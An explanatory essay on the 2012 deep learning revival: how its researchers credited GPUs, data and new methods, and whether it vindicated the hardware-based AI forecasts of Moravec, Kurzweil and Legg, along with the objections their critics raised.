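# How the deep learning revival was read as vindicating compute-based forecasts of AI

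## The 2012 revival and how its researchers explained it

Deep learning builds AI systems from neural networks with many layers, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The idea of a neural network goes back to the 1950s, but by the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had given up on training deep ones. The deep learning revival is the return of these networks to the centre of AI research. Most accounts date it to 2012, when a network from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Many of the researchers involved gave the GPU-and-data account of the revival, which credits it to fast, cheap graphics processors and very large collections of labelled data that their predecessors had lacked.

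The 2012 revival mattered well beyond computer vision. Some forecasters, most fully the roboticist Hans Moravec, had long argued that trends in computer hardware show when machines will match human abilities. Such compute-based forecasts date human-level or transformative AI by when enough computation becomes available or affordable. "Compute" means the amount of calculation a system uses, counted in arithmetic operations. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication, and training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model once. If faster hardware had brought neural networks back, the revival seemed to support these forecasts. Whether it actually supported them depends on its cause, and the earliest evidence of that is what the systems' builders did and how they explained their results.

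### Networks, training and graphics processors

An artificial neuron is a small formula. It takes numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the slides they prepared for the contest, wrote it for three inputs as

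x = w₁f(z₁) + w₂f(z₂) + w₃f(z₃),

where x is the neuron's total input and f(x) is its output. Neurons that read the same inputs form a layer, and a deep network is a stack of layers. In an image classifier the first layer reads pixel values and the last gives a probability for each possible label. The weights, also known as parameters, hold what the network has learned.

Training finds good values for the weights. It starts with random values, runs a labelled image forward through the layers and measures how far the output is from the correct label. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would make the error larger or smaller. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains that the algorithm adjusts the final layer first, uses the results to calculate the adjustments for the layer before it,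 and continues back to the start. The calculation uses the chain rule from school calculus. Each adjustment is tiny, so training repeats the cycle over thousands or millions of examples, and sometimes far more.

Nearly all of this computation is matrix multiplication. The 2012 network had a layer of 4,096 neurons, each receiving 4,096 outputs from the layer below. The layer's weights form a square matrix, or table of numbers, and processing one image takes about 16.8 million multiplications and roughly as many additions. The network processes images in batches. With a batch of 128, the layer multiplies one matrix by another, which takes about 2.1 billion multiplications. The backward pass needs two more products of the same size, one to carry the error down to the previous layer and one to calculate the weight adjustments. The entries in each resulting matrix don't depend on one another,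 so a machine with many arithmetic units can compute thousands of them at once.

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is such a machine. Manufacturers developed it for video games, and programmers had to express any other problem as a set of graphics operations until 2007, when Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its cards. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used a desktop card with 240 cores; the ordinary processor (CPU) in the same computer had two. The card had room for so many cores because its designers used fewer transistors for the caching and control circuits that let a CPU handle varied programs. Moving data between the computer's main memory and the card was slow, so Raina and colleagues kept all the weights on the card throughout training and sent examples across in large blocks. Their networks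 trained 12 to 72 times faster than on the two-core CPU. The gain was greatest for the largest networks, whose big matrices kept the whole card busy. A design that cut the image into patches, and so split the arithmetic into many small matrices, ran only about ten times faster.

### The contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million photographs from the web, which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled in roughly 22,000 categories. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest on a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. The main score was the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses.

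The Toronto team called its entry SuperVision, but it became known as AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" describes a network with 60 million parameters and 650,000 neurons in eight layers. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards and went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times. AlexNet's top-5 error in the contest was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

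The 15.3% error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. One network trained on the contest images alone had an error rate of 18.2%. The runner-up had also averaged several classifiers, built on image features that researchers had designed by hand. So a single network, which two gaming cards could train in under a week, accounted for about eight of the eleven points between first and second place.

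Neural networks running on graphics cards had succeeded before 2012. Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) traces them back to 2004 and describes a 2011 traffic-sign contest in which a group of GPU-trained networks beat human performance. Markoff's New York Times report *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (2012) gave the scores as 99.46% for the program and 99.22% for the best of 32 people. *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, by Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, reported before the Toronto result that the same laboratory in Lugano had set records on three smaller image benchmarks. The 2012 network differed in winning on a large set of ordinary photographs, and most of the computer-vision field switched to the method within a year or two.

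### What the researchers credited

Raina and colleagues had made the case for hardware three years before the contest. Published networks of the type they studied had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters. They wanted to train networks with 100 million, and using a graphics card cut the training time for a network of that size from several weeks to around a day. They measured only speed, and conjectured that bigger networks would also be better. They drew an analogy to language processing, where simple models had beaten sophisticated ones because researchers could train them on far more text.

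A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) tested something like that conjecture in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. They asked whether the elaborate methods then in fashion were needed. They trained large but otherwise plain networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using the old backpropagation algorithm and random starting weights. A graphics card ran the training steps forty times faster than a CPU. Their best network had 12.1 million weights and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits after 114.5 hours of training, which would have taken around half a year without the card. They concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", but added that the future would belong to methods that combined the two.

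This result comes closer than any other early evidence to testing better hardware with the method held constant, and it does favour hardware. But the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The best earlier methods had made 39 and 40 errors, so the improvement was only four or five digits. Larger networks did not always do better, since one with 8.9 million weights spread over nine equal hidden layers made 44 errors, while one with 6.7 million weights in fewer layers made 41. The networks were otherwise plain, but the team used a newer technique to train them. They distorted every training image afresh at the start of each pass, which gave the network a practically endless supply of examples, and they credited those distortions for its ability to handle digits it had not seen.

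Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton made the boldest statement about scale in the AlexNet paper. They wrote that GPU memory and the training time they would tolerate limited the size of their network, and that their experiments suggested results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". Hinton put it more loosely to Markoff that November: one need only "keep making it bigger and faster, and it will get better". At Google, Le and colleagues (2012) reasoned similarly in *Building High-Level Features*. They argued that researchers usually shrank their datasets and models to finish training in a practical time, and that this prevented networks from learning high-level features. They therefore enlarged the dataset, the model and the computing resources together. This was sensible engineering, but because all three changed at once, the result is nearly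 useless as evidence of which one caused the improvement.

Hinton later compressed his diagnosis of the earlier failure into a list, and it exists in more than one version. In the slides of his online course, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, in *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, gave these reasons why backpropagation had disappointed in the 1990s:

- computers were thousands of times too slow
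- labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small
- deep networks were too small and their starting weights were not sensible

Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo attribute a harsher version to him, in which computers were millions of times too slow, datasets were thousands of times too small, the starting weights were chosen in a "stupid" way, and the non-linearity (the fixed function f inside each neuron) was the wrong type. People who cite this list in support of the GPU-and-data account tend to leave out the last two items, which are about methods.

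Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal divided the credit differently. In Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* (2016), he attributed the advances that enabled deep learning to a 2006 method for training deeper networks one layer at a time, a 2011 change to the calculation inside each neuron, and the discovery that random noise during training helps. He then named graphics processors (GPUs) and labelled data as "two crucial factors" that aided these techniques, and put the speed gain from GPUs at tenfold.

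*A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (Dean, 2022) gives hardware the most credit. Jeffrey Dean, who led research at Google, had written an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training one network across many processors, convinced that using 64 of them instead of one would let networks tackle more interesting problems. He wrote that they actually needed about a million times the computing power of 1990, which Moore's law began to provide around 2008. This figure is consistent with Bengio's factor of ten, since Bengio compared two kinds of chip at one moment and Dean compared computing power in 1990 and around 2008. But Moore's law may not account for the whole million. Cireşan and colleagues put the growth in computing power per euro at a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade, or about 4,000 to 250,000 over 18 years. The rest would have to come from the switch to graphics cards or from bigger budgets.

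### The ideas in the same systems

AlexNet also used many methods, the central one being convolution. A convolutional layer slides the same small set of weights across the whole image, so it can recognise a pattern anywhere after learning it in one place. This is why the network had 630 million connections but only 60 million parameters. Convolution saves calculation and memory, and it also builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that position matters little. Krizhevsky and colleagues thought they needed such assumptions because even ImageNet was too small to specify the task by examples alone.

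The table lists the main ingredients, their ages and their effects. The effects are taken from the AlexNet paper, mostly from ablations, experiments that remove one component to measure its effect. Top-1 error is the share of pictures for which the program's first guess is wrong.

| Ingredient | In use since | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970s and 1980s | trains the whole network |
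| Convolutional layers | 1980; with backpropagation by 1990 | removing one middle layer costs about 2 points of top-1 error |
| Max-pooling (keeping only the strongest response in each neighbourhood) | 1992 | letting neighbourhoods overlap gains 0.4 points |
| Altered copies of training images | 2003 or earlier | colour changes gain over 1 point; shifts and reflections prevent severe overfitting |
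| Rectified linear units | 2010 | a smaller test network trains six times faster |
| Response normalisation (competition between neighbouring neurons) | 2012, with a similar scheme in 2009 | gains 1.4 points |
| Dropout | 2012 | prevents severe overfitting, at twice the training steps |

A network overfits when it memorises its training images and does poorly on new ones. Dropout counters this by switching off each neuron in certain layers with probability one half each time the network processes a training image, so no neuron can depend on particular others being active.

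The rectified linear unit sped up training much as a faster computer would have. Older networks used a smooth function, tanh, that flattens out for large inputs, and where it is flat the training signal almost vanishes. The rectified unit instead uses f(x) = max(0, x), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked it first among the unusual features of their design and wrote that they could not have experimented with networks this large using the traditional functions. If the sixfold saving carried over to AlexNet, training with tanh would have taken about five weeks instead of six days. Economists of AI would now call this algorithmic progress, an improvement in methods that yields the same result for less compute.

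The paper reports gains from both scale and ideas. Spreading the network over two cards allowed twice as many filters in most of the convolutional layers, which lowered top-1 error by 1.7 points compared with a one-card version. The researchers noted that this comparison favoured the smaller network, so the true gain from size was probably larger. Response normalisation, which needs no second card, lowered error by 1.4 points. The arrangement of the weights mattered as well as their number, since removing any one of the middle convolutional layers raised error by about 2 points, though each holds at most 1% of the parameters.

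One of the ideas that revived interest in deep networks was absent from AlexNet, the network that convinced the field. Bengio counted the layer-by-layer training of 2006 among the breakthroughs, and researchers usually justified it as a way to give a deep network good starting weights. Cireşan and colleagues did without it in 2010 and drew small random numbers instead. AlexNet did the same, with one adjustment that gave its rectified units positive inputs early on, although the Toronto team still expected the older technique to help. The absence of layer-by-layer training from AlexNet counts against any account that credits the revival to whatever was new in the preceding years.

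### What the testimony can establish

There is little reason to doubt what researchers reported about their own hardware limits. The AlexNet paper reports that 3 gigabytes of memory per graphics card limited the size of its network, and Raina and colleagues reported that a CPU needed more than a day for a million examples, while a graphics card needed 29 minutes. These reports are much weaker evidence of what would have happened under other conditions. None of the researchers trained a 1990 design on ImageNet with 2012 hardware, or examined how far the methods of 2012 would have got on the machines of 1990.

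The researchers' explanations also changed. A few slides after blaming slow computers and small datasets, Hinton and colleagues listed problems with backpropagation itself: it needed labels, it was slow in deep networks, and it could get stuck in poor solutions that no small adjustment would improve. Bengio wrote in 2016 that the last problem was largely a myth, which researchers had dispelled only in the past year. Hinton told Mitchell, in the podcast *Machine Learning*, that in the 1980s he had withdrawn as an author of a book on neural networks because he thought backpropagation "a silly idea" compared with a rival design of his own. When the AlexNet paper was republished in 2017, its new prologue said that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". Its epilogue gave much of the credit to the pioneers of convolutional networks and called the ImageNet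 dataset the essential missing ingredient. These explanations may all be true, which makes it hard to use them to pick a main cause.

Three different claims tend to travel together under the GPU-and-data account, and the evidence for one is often taken as evidence for the others.

The testimony is good evidence for the necessity claim, which is that the revival could not have happened without more compute. Le and colleagues used a large cluster of computers, and *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* treats clusters and GPUs as alternative routes to the same end, so the testimony does not single out graphics cards. Most of the same witnesses say that labelled data was also necessary.

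A compute-based forecast needs the timing claim, which is that the growth of compute predicts when abilities arrive. This requires that someone can name the necessary amount of compute in advance, and that nothing else causes a delay once that amount is available. In 1990 Dean was right that networks needed more compute, but his estimate of how much was off by a factor of about 16,000. At the growth rates Cireşan and colleagues gave, that is an error of 14 to 21 years. The later figure of a million was inferred from the date when networks began to work, so it cannot count as a prediction of that date. The two versions of Hinton's list differ a thousandfold on how slow the computers had been, which corresponds to another 10 to 15 years at the same rates.

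The share claim is that compute accounts for most of the progress. It could be false even if the other two claims are true, because compute might be indispensable and might track the dates well while better methods supplied half the improvement. Testing it means estimating how far performance would have risen if hardware had improved while methods stayed fixed, and then the reverse. AlexNet shows why the two contributions are hard to separate. Rectified units and two GPUs together made it possible to train a very large network in a week, so the value of each depended on the other.

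## Forecasts of human-level AI from hardware trends before 2012

Several forecasters made the timing claim between 1976 and 2011, before the 2012 revival. Most of them estimated how much computation the human brain performs, compared it with the computers of the day, and used the falling price of hardware to work out when a machine of that power would become affordable. Hans Moravec made such forecasts in 1976, 1988 and 1998, and he published enough of his arithmetic for readers to check it.

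### Moravec's 1976 essay

In the 1970s Moravec was a student at Stanford under John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, and worked on a vehicle that steered itself with a television camera. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) argued that weak computers were a major reason for AI's disappointing progress. He compared the problem to flight. An aircraft with too little engine power is extremely hard to build, but with enough power almost anything will fly, and engineers can refine the wings afterwards.

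He began with human vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated the eye as producing million-pixel images, ten per second. The brain's visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as detecting edges. He inferred that the brain applies about a thousand such operations to each image:

10 images per second × 1,000 operations per image = 10,000 operations per second,

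where each operation covers a whole million-pixel image. The standard computer in AI laboratories was Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-10. Tightly written code needed at least ten seconds to apply one operation to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, or about a sixteenth of a million, so a million-pixel image would take 160 seconds. The PDP-10 was therefore too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. Moravec took off a factor of about ten because a programmable computer can skip operations that a particular picture doesn't need, which left human vision equal to roughly 100,000 PDP-10s.

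He also estimated the power of the whole brain, using information theory. He defined a machine's compute power as

log₂N / t,

where N is the number of different states it could move to next and t is the time each move takes. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change every millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. The PDP-10 managed at most about 10 million. The ratio is about four million, which he rounded to a million. This calculation treats a neuron as a simple switch, and Moravec admitted that the data behind it were scanty.

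Moravec based the date on the price of an electronic function, which had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950. He expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, as microprocessors found a mass market, and tenfold in the five years after that. He estimated that $1,000 would already buy a machine somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, with parts ordered in quantity. A million of these machines would cost $1 billion in 1976, and the same power would cost $1 million in 1986, so he concluded that human equivalence was about ten years away.

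### McCarthy's objection

In a page of notes written the same month, *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) saw no guarantee that AI's current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the present processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled McCarthy's joke that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins" to make the missing breakthroughs. Yet McCarthy allowed that the shortest path "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power". These views are compatible, since plentiful computing lets researchers succeed with cruder programs even if a cleverer program could do without it.

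Moravec had written that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them. McCarthy also disputed this, calling it "simply false" and answering with Moravec's own arithmetic. Given enough time and memory, a slow computer can do any calculation that a fast one can. If vision takes a thousand operations per image, and a PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each operation, it could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. The newer KL-10 would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy argued that he should have been able to demonstrate the brute-force solution on a single picture.

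This is a good test, and no program of 1976 could have passed it. The missing program was a separate obstacle that faster hardware would not have directly removed. Moravec kept the sentence about brute-force solutions in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), which he revised in 1978, but he added something closer to an answer. His vehicle's program took several minutes per image, and testing a change often meant processing tens of images. He could not try some promising ideas because they would have made the program another ten or a hundred times slower, so that each test took days or weeks instead of hours.

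Researchers may therefore need fast computers to find the right program, even if a slow computer could run it afterwards. Training time later limited the AlexNet team in a similar way. The mechanism is plausible, but it weakens the forecast because the number of trials needed to find a program doesn't follow from the computing power of a brain.

### The retina and the 1998 estimate

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it unusually well, and robot-vision programs did similar work. The retina sends signals down a million nerve fibres, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times per second. A program needed about 100 instructions for one comparable detection, so matching the retina would take

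1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times per second = 1 billion instructions per second.

These forecasts usually give computer speeds in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Moravec estimated that matching the retina's performance would take 1,000 MIPS. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and concluded that matching the brain's overall performance would take 100 million MIPS.

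The step from retina to brain is the weakest part of the calculation. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat and highly specialised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more in the same volume. He used the signals passing between groups of cortical neurons to make a rough estimate of 10 billion MIPS for the brain, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Scaling by number of neurons instead of volume would lower Moravec's estimate, because the brain has only about 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Moravec argued that volume is the better guide because evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so it should maximise computation per unit of volume.

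Other estimates span a wide range. In *Brain limits*, Merkle scaled up from the retina by neuron count and got 1 trillion to 100 trillion operations per second. The top of that range equals Moravec's 100 million MIPS if one operation counts as one instruction. Coefficient Giving's *Brain computation report*, a later and more thorough study, judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough, and put the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. It made this conditional on having the right software, "which may be very hard to create".

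Hardware forecasters can tolerate large errors in their estimates of the brain's computing power because computing power per dollar grows exponentially. If it doubles every 18 months, a tenfold error moves the forecast date by five years and a hundredfold error moves it by ten. The difference between estimates of 10¹⁴ and 10²¹ would still move it by 35 years.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power, 100 million MIPS, against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so for chess Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS. This is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess.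 But nobody had measured the fraction. If Deep Blue had needed a tenth of the power, one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the check adds little support to the estimate.

Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take 100 million MIPS. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of that, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he didn't think anyone would spend tens of millions of dollars on imitating one person, so he asked when the necessary power would cost about $1,000. He plotted the price and speed of 150 machines built since 1900. Computing power had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. From this he predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

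The last entry in the table of machines that accompanies the paper is a 1997 Gateway personal computer with 350 MIPS for $2,950, or about 119 MIPS per $1,000. Reaching 100 million MIPS per $1,000 takes just under 20 doublings, which would end in about 2017 at the 12-month rate, 2027 at the 18-month rate and 2036 at the two-year rate. "Before 2030" therefore assumes roughly the 18-month rate of the 1980s, which was more cautious than the 12-month rate Moravec believed he was seeing.

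### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec reconciled AI's slow progress between 1960 and 1990 with the view that computing power sets the field's pace by arguing that AI programs had hardly shared in the growth of that power. Computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful in those years, but the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, because AI groups multiplied and spent less on each machine as computers got cheaper. In the late 1950s the main centres used machines like the IBM 704, which cost as much as a supercomputer. By the 1970s they had PDP-10s, in the early 1980s $100,000 VAX computers, and soon afterwards $10,000 workstations. By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer offered the same 1 MIPS, and researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper. The power available to individual programs then doubled yearly, to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998,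 while programs learned to transcribe speech and robot vehicles drove across the country.

Without this claim, those thirty years would be strong evidence against the forecast. Moravec's table supports a weaker version of the claim. It lists the IBM 704 at 0.05 MIPS, the PDP-1 of 1960 at 0.12, the PDP-10 at 0.66, the VAX at 1 and the Sun-3 workstation of 1986 at 2. AI's typical machines therefore became roughly 16 times faster between 1960 and 1986, far less than the general growth in computing. His evidence that faster machines then caused the progress of the 1990s is a correlation. He matched levels of power to the abilities that appeared with them, such as following a white line at 1 MIPS and a road at 100 MIPS, but did not run the older programs on the newer machines.

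Robin Hanson, then a health-policy researcher at Berkeley, asked whose computer determined the pace of AI progress. If progress depended on the median researcher's computer, Hanson pointed out, a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depended on the most powerful computer available to any AI researcher, Moravec needed data on those machines. Hanson believed some researchers had used Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

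Moravec answered that AI researchers had never been able to afford real supercomputers, and that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they didn't need such machines. A few laboratories had Connection Machines, but in 1992 he got only about 40 MIPS from one with 4,096 processors, while his desktop workstation gave him 20. He estimated that giving all of AI's equipment to 1% of its sites would have put those sites about seven years ahead, though he thought the political reaction would have cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that, by Moravec's logic, this would have been an improvement even with the cut.

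Moravec then built a simple model in which a thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year and each have a 100-MIPS computer that costs the same. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. The researchers succeed in year 20, when their machines become powerful enough. Concentrating the computers on 500 researchers brings the date forward to year 19, on 125 researchers to year 17, and on ten researchers to year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. He wrote that much of the progress depended on luck, and that luck depended on "having enough lottery tickets".

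Hanson said that the model lacked a production function, a formula for how the rate of successful trials depends on both computing power and the number of researchers. He added that if extra researchers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. The timing claim is therefore incomplete, because if the number of researchers matters, the date depends on how fast they make discoveries, which hardware trends don't show.

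Hanson also suspected that the examples were biased. Progress had followed hardware in chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting, but many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they believed processing speed limited progress there. They had chosen problems they thought were limited by the amount of knowledge in a program. Moravec thought this choice was a mistake. He answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge.

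When Hanson asked whether gathering that knowledge would also keep pace with hardware, Moravec partly conceded the point. He said that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received vastly more computing power, and that larger systems would need much more data gathering than anyone had attempted. Under the conditions of the time, he still considered computing power "the pacing factor for AI", and he hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for the rest. His forecast therefore also depended on the supply of data, which he did not extrapolate.

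Włodzisław Duch, a computational-intelligence researcher in Poland, objected on grounds closer to McCarthy's. In the fuller record of the commentary, he said that an intelligent machine needs the proper structure as well as speed. He cited the "fifth generation" AI project, which had emphasised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second and had produced little. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only about a thousand times smaller than a human's, while he estimated that computers fell short by a factor of a hundred million. Moravec argued reasonably that the computing power was necessary, but Duch had already granted that.

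### How the dates moved

Moravec's predicted dates moved as he changed his estimate of the brain's computing power and the kind of machine he had in mind. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he put the brain at 10 trillion operations per second by scaling up from the retina by number of neurons. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, which raised the figure to 100 trillion. The title page of his later article *Rise of the Robots* gives a date for when machines will rival human intelligence, which is a different event from the arrival of the hardware.

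| Forecast | Power needed, per second | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 essay | about 1 trillion instructions (a million PDP-10s) | $1 million of processors | about 1986 |
| Late 1970s, as recalled in 2004 | about 1 trillion operations | supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | about 20 years ahead |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10 trillion operations | $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 |
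| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10 trillion operations | $1,000 personal computer | by 2030 |
| 1998 paper | 100 trillion instructions | home computer | before 2030 |
| *Rise of the Robots* | 100 trillion instructions | robot "brains" that start to rival human intelligence | by 2050 |

Four changes to the inputs account for most of the forecast's shift from 1986 to the 2020s. If prices fall tenfold every five years, a brain estimate a hundred times higher adds ten years, and a budget of $1,000 instead of $1 million adds fifteen. The 1976 calculation also assumed that prices would fall faster than their measured trend, and correcting this adds about five years. Its starting price was too low. In Moravec's later table, the best value of 1977 is the Commodore PET, with 0.06 MIPS for $1,500, so $1,000 bought less than a tenth of the power he had assumed. Correcting that adds roughly another five years.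 The total is about 35 years, which moves 1986 to around 2021.

The long-run hardware trend was therefore not the main source of error. The same trend gives very different dates depending on what a forecaster assumes about the brain and about how much someone will pay. Moravec's own accounts of the budget also differ. In his 1976 essay, he expected the hardware to cost $1 million, but in 2004 he recalled that the ten-year forecast of the 1970s had required an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme and a few billion dollars.

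Moravec was also inconsistent about how soon intelligence would follow the hardware. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected robots with most human abilities between 2030 and 2040, after earlier generations had learned to move, adapt and imagine. In 1998 he told a commentator that he was happy to keep working "patiently towards AI around 2020". Counting *Rise of the Robots*, his published dates for human-level AI span about thirty years, so it matters which one a later reader credits.

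### Kurzweil and Legg

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a similar method but estimated the brain's computing power differently. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection. This gave 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, about 200 times Moravec's 1998 figure. He still expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by around 2020, because he thought the doubling time would keep shrinking, a pattern he called the law of accelerating returns.

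In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil cautiously estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and again expected $1,000 to buy that much by around 2020. He predicted human-level AI in 2029 and a "singularity" in 2045, in which machine intelligence would transform human life. He expected the software to come largely from scanning the brain and copying its methods. The nine-year gap between affordable hardware and human-level AI therefore depended on progress in neuroscience, which cannot be predicted from trends in computer prices.

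Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, gave a probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AI instead of a single date. According to AIgazine's *AGI probability forecast from 2009 points to 2028 timeline*, his 2009 forecast had its most likely year near 2025 and its average around 2028. He kept the same figures at the end of 2011. The average was later than the most likely year because he gave substantial probability to much later dates.

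Legg has said that Kurzweil's 1999 book persuaded him that computing power would keep growing exponentially. He expected the growth in computing and data to give researchers a strong incentive to find algorithms that could use them. In IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*, he recalled thinking it "very likely that we'll start to discover scalable algorithms". His argument explains why the ideas should arrive at about the same time as the hardware, a link that McCarthy and Hanson found missing. But he gave no rate of discovery, and he offered this account after the revival, when he knew that such algorithms had appeared.

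### The software Moravec expected

Moravec expected learning to replace hand-written rules as computers grew faster. In his 1998 paper he observed that the best 1-MIPS programs were carefully crafted by hand, while programs at 100 MIPS had so many adjustable numbers that learning set them better than a programmer could. Programs for reading printed text had already gone through this change. He also predicted that large computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would process big training sets, and that manufacturers would copy the results into many cheap machines. Companies later trained and distributed neural networks in much the same way. His dates, however, were for hardware that could run a finished mind, and he did not separately forecast the compute needed to train one.

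Moravec did not expect neural networks to be the successful method. In *The Universal Robot* he listed them with expert systems and fuzzy logic among the "well publicized fads" of the 1980s. He wrote that these fads produced simple demonstrations and then stalled on real problems. In 1998 he told Sandberg that more specialised ways of organising learning and control seemed much better for robots.

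Moravec was also sceptical of the kind of chip that the AlexNet team would later use. In the 1998 commentary, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen suggested that special-purpose hardware might bring human-level AI sooner. Moravec agreed that such hardware sometimes helped, citing graphics hardware, but warned that its advantage "may be fleeting" because general-purpose processors tended to catch up. Eleven years later, Raina and colleagues found that graphics cards still had a large advantage in training neural networks. Mistakes like these don't refute a compute-based forecast, because it doesn't specify which method or chip will succeed. For the same reason, the success of neural networks on graphics cards only weakly supports it, since a breakthrough by almost any other method that needed a lot of computing would have fitted equally well.

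## How forecasters read the revival as a vindication

After 2012, several writers argued that deep learning had proved Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg right, though they did not all credit the same part of the forecasts. A compute-based forecast can be right or wrong about the hardware trend, the brain's computing power, the date, and whether workable methods existed or would soon be found and needed only more computing power. The writers agree most about the methods and least about the date.

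### What each writer credits

In a 2015 blog post, the deep-learning researcher Tim Dettmers accepted one of Kurzweil's arguments but rejected his dates. Kurzweil expected the software for human-level AI to arrive later than the hardware, because researchers can develop it only on fast machines. Dettmers thought deep learning fitted this pattern, since sound ideas from the 1990s had not worked until researchers could run them on graphics processors. But he considered Kurzweil's brain estimate far too low, because it treats the connections between neurons as passive cables. Dettmers cited newer experiments suggesting that a neuron's input branches process signals themselves, and he compared a single neuron to a small convolutional network. He concluded that a singularity was unlikely this century. His own inputs are inconsistent, however, since he gives the adult brain about 10 trillion connections,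 or roughly 116 per neuron, but puts the average neuron at 5,000 to 25,000.

Other writers preferred the older, lower estimates. *On AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, took Moravec's 10¹³ and Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ operations per second as good starting points. It argued that higher figures describe the computation needed to simulate a physical brain, which is more than the useful computation the brain performs. That argument would have been just as good before 2012, so the post is evidence that the old estimates were back in use, but not that deep learning had confirmed them.

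The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made the boldest claim of vindication in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay about OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The hypothesis is that enlarging simple neural networks, with matching data and compute, will by itself yield much more general intelligence. Branwen wrote that pioneers like Moravec had expected compute to become cheap enough for insect-level systems in the 2010s and for the first sub-human systems in the 2020s, and that "these forecasts are holding up". He had dismissed this way of thinking in the 2000s, partly because no general algorithm then existed that could use the extra power, but he now conceded that "the algorithms did come".

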